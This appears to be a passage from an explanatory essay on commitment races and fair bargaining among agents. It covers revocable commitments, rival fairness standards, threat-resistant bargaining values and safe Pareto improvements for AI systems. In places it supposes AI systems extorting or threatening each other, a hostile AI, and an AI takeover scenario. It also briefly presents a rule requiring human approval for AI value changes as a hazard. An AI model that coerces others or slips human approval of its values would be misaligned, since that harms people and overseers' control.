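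On 13 April the post's author put the chance that the solution works at only 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately before committing. A note of 16 April described a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent can gain by making an exception for opponents who committed without foreseeing that it would make one. Yielding to them is better than fighting, and the exception doesn't encourage them to commit, because they didn't know about it. But an agent that rushes into a commitment without understanding why it might work can then win, and the race may start again. The driver who waits in the Chicken model makes much the same exception.

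In the comments, a reader argued that refusing an unyielding opponent punishes the earlier decision to make it unyielding. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about a piece of cardboard that somebody has written a move on. If such opponents became common, people would suspect that whoever made them was unfair and refuse them all. The punishment works only if whoever made the earlier decision could foresee the refusal. The post's author came to think that even a simple mind might foresee it if the more complex agent's decision followed from a simple rule, much as Drescher's weak predictor can foresee a stronger agent's choice. The post's author still defended graded punishment as a way to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

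### Commitments that can be taken back

Even if agents do race, they may avoid a crash if they can revoke their commitments in time. A protocol called Boomerang, which one researcher proposed in response to Kokotajlo's argument, is based on this idea. All the agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, which records when each one arrived. The protocol has three basic rules:

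- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and nobody can shorten the delay.
- Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or revoke the commitment, and opens it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has a reason to keep it secret.
- An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other commitment becomes binding first.

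Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken with a delay of one minute. Crashing is worth −100, swerving is worth −20, and going straight while the other swerves is worth 10. Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into the game. Bob hasn't seen this when he throws out his own a second later. In ordinary Chicken they would now certainly crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "revoke if Alice keeps hers", while Alice can only decide to keep or revoke. She keeps her commitment, so Bob's is revoked and he swerves.

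If Alice's decision is independent of Bob's, his conditional decision can't do worse than an unconditional one to go straight. Both give the same result if she revokes, and if she doesn't, the conditional decision gets him −20 instead of −100. He would have a reason to go straight regardless only if she might foresee it and back down.

A fourth rule lets the agents bargain. An agent whose commitment becomes binding later may let the earlier agent make its decision depend on that later commitment. Bob can then offer to stop, admit publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1, provided she revokes her commitment. If she accepts, she gets 11 instead of 10 and he gets −1 instead of −20.

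Under the protocol, both drivers still want to publish as early as possible, because Alice gets the better position by being one second faster. The protocol is meant to limit them to a single race at the start, after which the agents have time to notice that their commitments clash.

The shared system also works only if agents can't easily bind themselves in some other way. The proposal treats this as the hardest part, and suggests that agents might stay with the system because everyone else uses it, or because its users punish anyone who commits elsewhere. An agent could also get around the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted third party to seal it. An agent that commits second might go straight on purpose, to earn a ruthless reputation for later games.

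When agents can predict each other, the recorded times don't determine whose decision responds to whose. If, before submitting her decision, Alice can foresee that Bob will go straight whatever she does, she does better by revoking her commitment, even though she published it first. Agents who influence each other only by prediction, without any causal contact, have no shared system on which to publish anything.

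## Dividing a gain when the two sides disagree about what is fair

Agents that commit before learning about each other can end up in conflict even if neither wants more than its fair share. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems rewrite themselves early on to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet years later, they go to war because neither can take its rule back. One reader of his post reported seeing groups of people fall out similarly because they enforced slightly different principles against each other.

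### Two standards for the same bargain

Suppose Alice and Bob can agree on any payoffs up to the curve y = 10 − x²/10, where x is Alice's payoff and y is Bob's, and both get zero if talks fail. Either could get as much as 10 if the other got nothing. Deals on the curve are Pareto-efficient, meaning neither can gain unless the other loses.

They can't split the gain evenly, because their payoffs have no common unit. Doubling every number on Alice's scale would leave her preferences the same but change which deal looked even. Both solutions avoid this problem by selecting the same deal whatever scale each person uses.

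The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. For Alice and Bob, the product is x × (10 − x²/10), which is highest when x is about 5.77 and y is about 6.67. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend the Nash solution to groups whose members can threaten to break away.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Alice and Bob could each get at most 10, so they receive equal payoffs of about 6.18.

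The two standards treat unused options differently. Suppose a new rule prevents Alice from getting more than 6. The Nash deal is still available and has the highest product, so it doesn't change. But Alice's maximum has fallen from 10 to 6, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives her only 4.68 and Bob 7.81. Supporters of the Nash solution can argue that losing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't matter, while supporters of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can argue that Alice has a weaker claim now that the most she could get is lower.

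The new rule also switches which side each standard favours. An agent that adopts a standard years before it bargains can't know which side that standard will help, so both of Kokotajlo's agents may sincerely believe their own standards are fair.

Without the new rule, Alice does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky and Bob under Nash. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob insists on Nash | Bob settles for Kalai-Smorodinsky |
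|---|---|---|
| **Alice settles for Nash** | 5.77, 6.67 | Somewhere between the two solutions |
| **Alice insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 0, 0 | 6.18, 6.18 |

Alice wants 6.18 and Bob wants 6.67, but a deal that gives Alice 6.18 leaves only 6.18 for Bob. If both insist, they reach no deal, and each loses about 6 over a difference of less than half a point. The game has the structure of Chicken, where insisting corresponds to going straight.

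### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose you are offered 4 and think 5 each is fair. Always accepting would encourage such offers, but always refusing would waste the whole 10. Yudkowsky would accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who keeps 6 if you accept, then averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so she would have done better to offer you 5.

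The same method works for any offer. The table's acceptance rates for unfair offers are upper limits, and the responder should accept them slightly less often than that.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| **4** | 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| **3** | 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| **1** | 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

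Whether the rule benefits the responder depends on which proposers he expects to meet. Suppose a share g of proposers foresee his policy and offer 5 if he follows the rule or 1 if he accepts anything. The rest always offer 4. The rule is better for him when g is above one in seven.

The rule does more harm when the proposer isn't trying to exploit anyone. Suppose she sincerely believes that she deserves 6 because she did more of the work. She offers 4, and one time in six the responder refuses and they both get nothing. On average she gets 5 instead of 6 and he gets 3.33 instead of 4. If each sincerely claims 7, the responder accepts an offer of 3 less than three times in seven. The proposer averages about 3 and the responder about 1.29, so more than half of the 10 is lost on average.

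The loss is much smaller when the standards are close. If Alice proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and Bob thinks the Nash deal is fair, he accepts about 93 per cent of the time, and they average 5.77 each. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, children who practise a game of this kind come to reject fewer offers because they gradually agree on what is fair. Two strangers who meet only once have no such practice.

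### Compromises that reward neither side

An earlier post by Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, avoids the lottery. Suppose you and another agent get 8 each if talks fail, and you think the fair deal is 12 each. The other agent sincerely thinks the fair deal is 11 for you and 13 for itself. If you accept that, you give others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But you can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for the other agent. It gets less than the 12 you would have given it, so it gains nothing by disagreeing with you. You also get less than the 11 it considers fair for you, so it can accept the deal for the same reason.

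More generally, each side prepares a list of deals that starts with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is less fair to the side that wrote the list and slightly worse for the other side. In Yudkowsky's example, a list might begin with 100 each, then 98 for oneself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two sides should reach a deal before the talks fail. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

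A commenter named Stuart suggested a more generous rule, under which each side gets what the other thinks is its fair share. Alice would get 5.77, her fair share by Bob's standard, and Bob would get 6.18, his fair share by Alice's.

| How they settle | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Both insist** | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice proposes, Bob sometimes refuses** | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| **Bob proposes, Alice sometimes refuses** | 5.35 | 6.18 |
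| **Each gets what the other thinks fair** | 5.77 | 6.18 |

Stuart's rule wastes the least of these, but under it Alice's idea of fairness affects only Bob's payoff, so she could declare that he deserves 3 and lose nothing. Another commenter pointed out that an agent who breaks ties by choosing whatever is worse for others would do that. Alice could also threaten to lower Bob's share unless he raised hers.

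Yudkowsky also wanted each step to carry a penalty because, without one, a few people willing to accept bad deals would give everyone else a reason to demand more. Two agents who had both raised their demands would then lose much of the possible gain when they met. A small penalty that grows with the disagreement addresses both problems, and sincere bargainers with similar standards of fairness lose little by it.

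### A standard that gives threats less weight

Choosing a standard of fairness is difficult partly because many standards reward threats. One example is the CoCo value, which applies when players can pay each other. As *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains, it relies on an imagined contest in which each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. Each player gets half of the best total they could achieve together, plus half of the winner's advantage in that contest if they won it, or minus the same amount if they lost.

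Suppose Bob can do something that would gain him $10 and cost Alice $100. Their combined total is highest if he doesn't do it. But doing it would leave him $110 ahead of her, so the CoCo value has Alice pay him half of that, $55, to refrain. If he finds a way to make the act cost her $1,000, the payment rises to $505.

The ROSE value, which appeared online in September 2022, removes this reward for making a threat nastier. In the simple case where Bob can act and Alice can only pay, she compensates him for what he gives up and keeps the rest of the benefit. So she pays $10 no matter how much the act would hurt her, and nothing if he wouldn't gain from it. For games in which both players can act, the ROSE value averages over which of them takes the initiative. Its author saw a resemblance to Yudkowsky's rule of stopping an opponent from getting more than one considers fair.

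One reader objected that this would ruin an honest baker. Once Bob has baked a loaf, he can only give it to Alice or throw it away, so he loses nothing by giving it to her, and she owes him about a cent. But the ingredients cost him $1. If they negotiate before he bakes, she should agree to pay $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want the bread, she should agree to pay $2.02 when she does.

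As with the photographer who has already taken his pictures, the answer depends on the point from which we measure the gain, and the ROSE value doesn't specify that point. A buyer who follows UDT pays enough to cover the ingredients if bakers foresee her policy before they bake.

The ROSE approach also has technical gaps. A player can still profit from certain conditional threats, which are hard to tell apart from conditional rewards. The author later reported a version that provably avoids this, but it needed much more work. Some games also have several ROSE values. The author suggested choosing among them through further rounds of bargaining, with a better fallback in each round, but a stubborn player could still hold out in any round.

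The ROSE value helps only if both sides adopt it. If Bob still prefers the Nash solution, the ROSE value gives him and Alice a third standard to disagree about. Still, it would make a better shared norm than the CoCo value, because people who follow it have less reason to invest in ways of hurting each other.

### Programs that look for a shared standard first

If the players can submit programs that read each other, the programs can try to agree before they fall back on penalties. In an online discussion of Soto's trade-off, one participant described such a program for Chicken. It first looks for a joint plan that both programs rank as best overall. If there is none, it limits the opponent to what the opponent would have received under its own top-ranked plan, minus a small penalty. Within that limit, it does as well for itself as it can.

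Suppose Alice and Bob submit programs like this, with a penalty of 0.1. Each program can accept both standards or only the one that favours its owner. If each accepts both, a coin toss decides which standard is used.

| | Bob accepts either | Bob accepts only Nash |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice accepts either** | 5.98, 6.42 | 5.77, 6.67 |
| **Alice accepts only Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 6.18, 6.18 | 5.67, 6.08 |

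A clash is now far less harmful than getting nothing. If Bob insists, Alice loses only 0.10 by insisting too, which gives her a reason to be flexible.

However, a milder clash also makes insisting more attractive. Alice gains 0.20 by insisting if Bob is flexible. With the fallback, insisting is better for her if she thinks the chance that Bob will insist is below about 67 per cent. If a clash left them with nothing, she would need to think it was below about 3 per cent.

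If each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will insist, both are flexible when a clash would leave them with nothing, and they average 5.98 and 6.42. With the fallback, both insist instead, which leaves them worse off, with 5.67 and 6.08.

DiGiovanni raises a related problem for Yudkowsky's lists of deals. Suppose Clippy, an AI system with goals hostile to ours, faces Friendly, a system that shares our goals. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to use the lists, Friendly will know that a disagreement can't end very badly and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had refused. But to make this promise credible, Friendly would have to prove how it would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

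### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach keeps each side's demands the same and changes what happens when they clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, or at least no worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. He and Vincent Conitzer later formalized it for people who bargain through representatives. Even if these people have no idea how their representatives will play, they can instruct the representatives to play a different game as they would have played the original, so that every possible result is at least as good for both sides.

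Suppose Alice and Bob keep their demands of 6.18 and 6.67 but agree that a clash will give them 3 each instead of nothing. The agreement benefits both if their demands clash and changes nothing if they are compatible, so neither has to accept the other's standard or estimate how likely a clash is. This advantage depends on their making the same demands as before, and the program example shows that they may have reason to change them.

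One way to apply the idea is to simulate a conflict. Two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if talks fail, they work out who would have won a war and honour that result without fighting. Another way is for an agent to give its successor a surrogate goal, so that others will threaten to do something harmless. For example, the successor might hate being shot with a water gun slightly more than it hates being shot with a real one. A robber then does at least as well by threatening it with the water gun, and if the successor refuses to pay, it is soaked rather than killed.

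The surrogate works only if the successor gives in to the new threat as often as it would have given in to the old one. If the successor gives in less often to a water gun, the robber goes back to using a real one. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't make an agent harder to rob, but it reduces the harm when the robber and the victim misjudge each other.

### When each side would agree to one

An improvement that would benefit both sides fails if either refuses to take part. DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied this problem in program games in 2024. Their programs can renegotiate. Each program follows its original strategy unless the result is a conflict and the other program can also renegotiate. In that case, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and if the proposals match, the programs carry them out.

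They found conditions under which each player prefers to submit such a program. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* summarizes the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. In Chicken, a driver who concedes gets 1, so two drivers who would have crashed for 0 get at least 1 each. If the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky deals are the only ones under consideration, Alice gets at least 5.77 and Bob at least 6.18. Stuart's rule gives them these same amounts, but here they don't have to settle on a particular improvement in advance.

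The result is strong because it applies to agents who each maximize their own expected payoff. But it relies on three assumptions:

- The players commit independently of each other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may survive without this assumption, but nobody has checked it fully.
- A player doesn't expect opponents who refuse to renegotiate to bargain harder against those who are willing. An opponent may lose the better fallback by bargaining harder, but it might respond only to whether someone renegotiates at all, without looking at the details.
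- Each player can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Without this, an offer to soften a conflict may invite exploitation.

The agenda considers the second and third assumptions as ways to prevent a safety net from encouraging higher demands. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not its opponent takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the opponent wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60 per cent satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that no safety net would be available.

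Participation independence is enough for the 2024 result, but it doesn't prevent the harm in the program example, because Alice and Bob might both raise their demands, hoping the other will take part. Foreknowledge independence would prevent that, but it is harder to arrange, and researchers disagree about whether agents need it.

Finding a safe improvement can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied promises that others can check only afterwards. For some cases, they found efficient ways to decide whether a safe improvement exists, and for others they proved that the question is computationally hard.

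The agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, is mostly about keeping these options open for AI systems. The Center expects capable systems to use safe improvements by default, but worries that people or early systems will rule them out by accident. For instance, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and to study which early decisions would remove an opponent's reason to take part.

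One reader asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni replied that they probably would, but that the stakes justify making it more likely. This is reasonable if early commitments are hard to reverse, since a system that commits before it understands the problem may no longer be free to act on the solution.

### Would a better decision theory settle it?

Yudkowsky developed TDT because he doubted that two highly rational agents who understood each other could do no better than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends being equally suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first should get nearly all of the gain.

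DiGiovanni argues that Alice and Bob's problem differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players want mutual cooperation and only need a way to rely on each other, which conditional programs can provide, while Alice and Bob disagree about which efficient deal to reach. Being more capable helps with the first kind of problem but not obviously with the second, because the obstacle is other agents, who may be just as capable.

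DiGiovanni argues that no way of bargaining is best against everyone, so there is no single best method that could win out over time. For example, the responder in the ultimatum game should follow Yudkowsky's rule if more than one proposer in seven responds to it, and accept anything if fewer do. Agents that have learned from different opponents, or started with different priors, can therefore reach different policies without making a mistake.

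He also doubts that competition favours theories like UDT in particular. A CDT agent can commit in advance to any policy that would serve it well in problems it expects to face, so it may do just as well there. That seems right about commitments made in time, but it doesn't cover retro blackmail, where a CDT agent sees no benefit in committing.

Another critic objected to the reasoning behind probabilistic refusal. Yudkowsky's responder penalizes offers that fall short of his idea of fairness, but an opponent could equally penalize him for having a different idea of fairness, to make him adopt hers. Yudkowsky answered that sensible agents won't compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other, and that he would simply refuse anyone who did. The critic replied that this refusal is itself based on an idea of fairness, one level up, and that the person who refuses loses money too.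 Yudkowsky therefore has to assume that his opponents won't compete in this way. The critic didn't show that this assumption is false, and many agents may well share it.

Dai is also less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He thinks the answer might be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as they can, or mixes racing and trading in some messy way. He warned against assuming that researchers already know what agents should do and only have to build AI systems that do it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution should have, without claiming to derive one.

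Kokotajlo suspects that no simple rule like CDT, EDT or UDT would do well among many different agents who learn about each other over time, and that a wise person might do better. He points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai was less reassured, because exploiters today have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, whereas a future exploiter might demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and let that system take over. AI systems that learn to bargain from people may also be no better at it than people are.

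DiGiovanni would leave most of the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems and focus on putting something like safe Pareto improvements in place before those systems have to choose. Kokotajlo agrees that people can postpone the choice to some extent.
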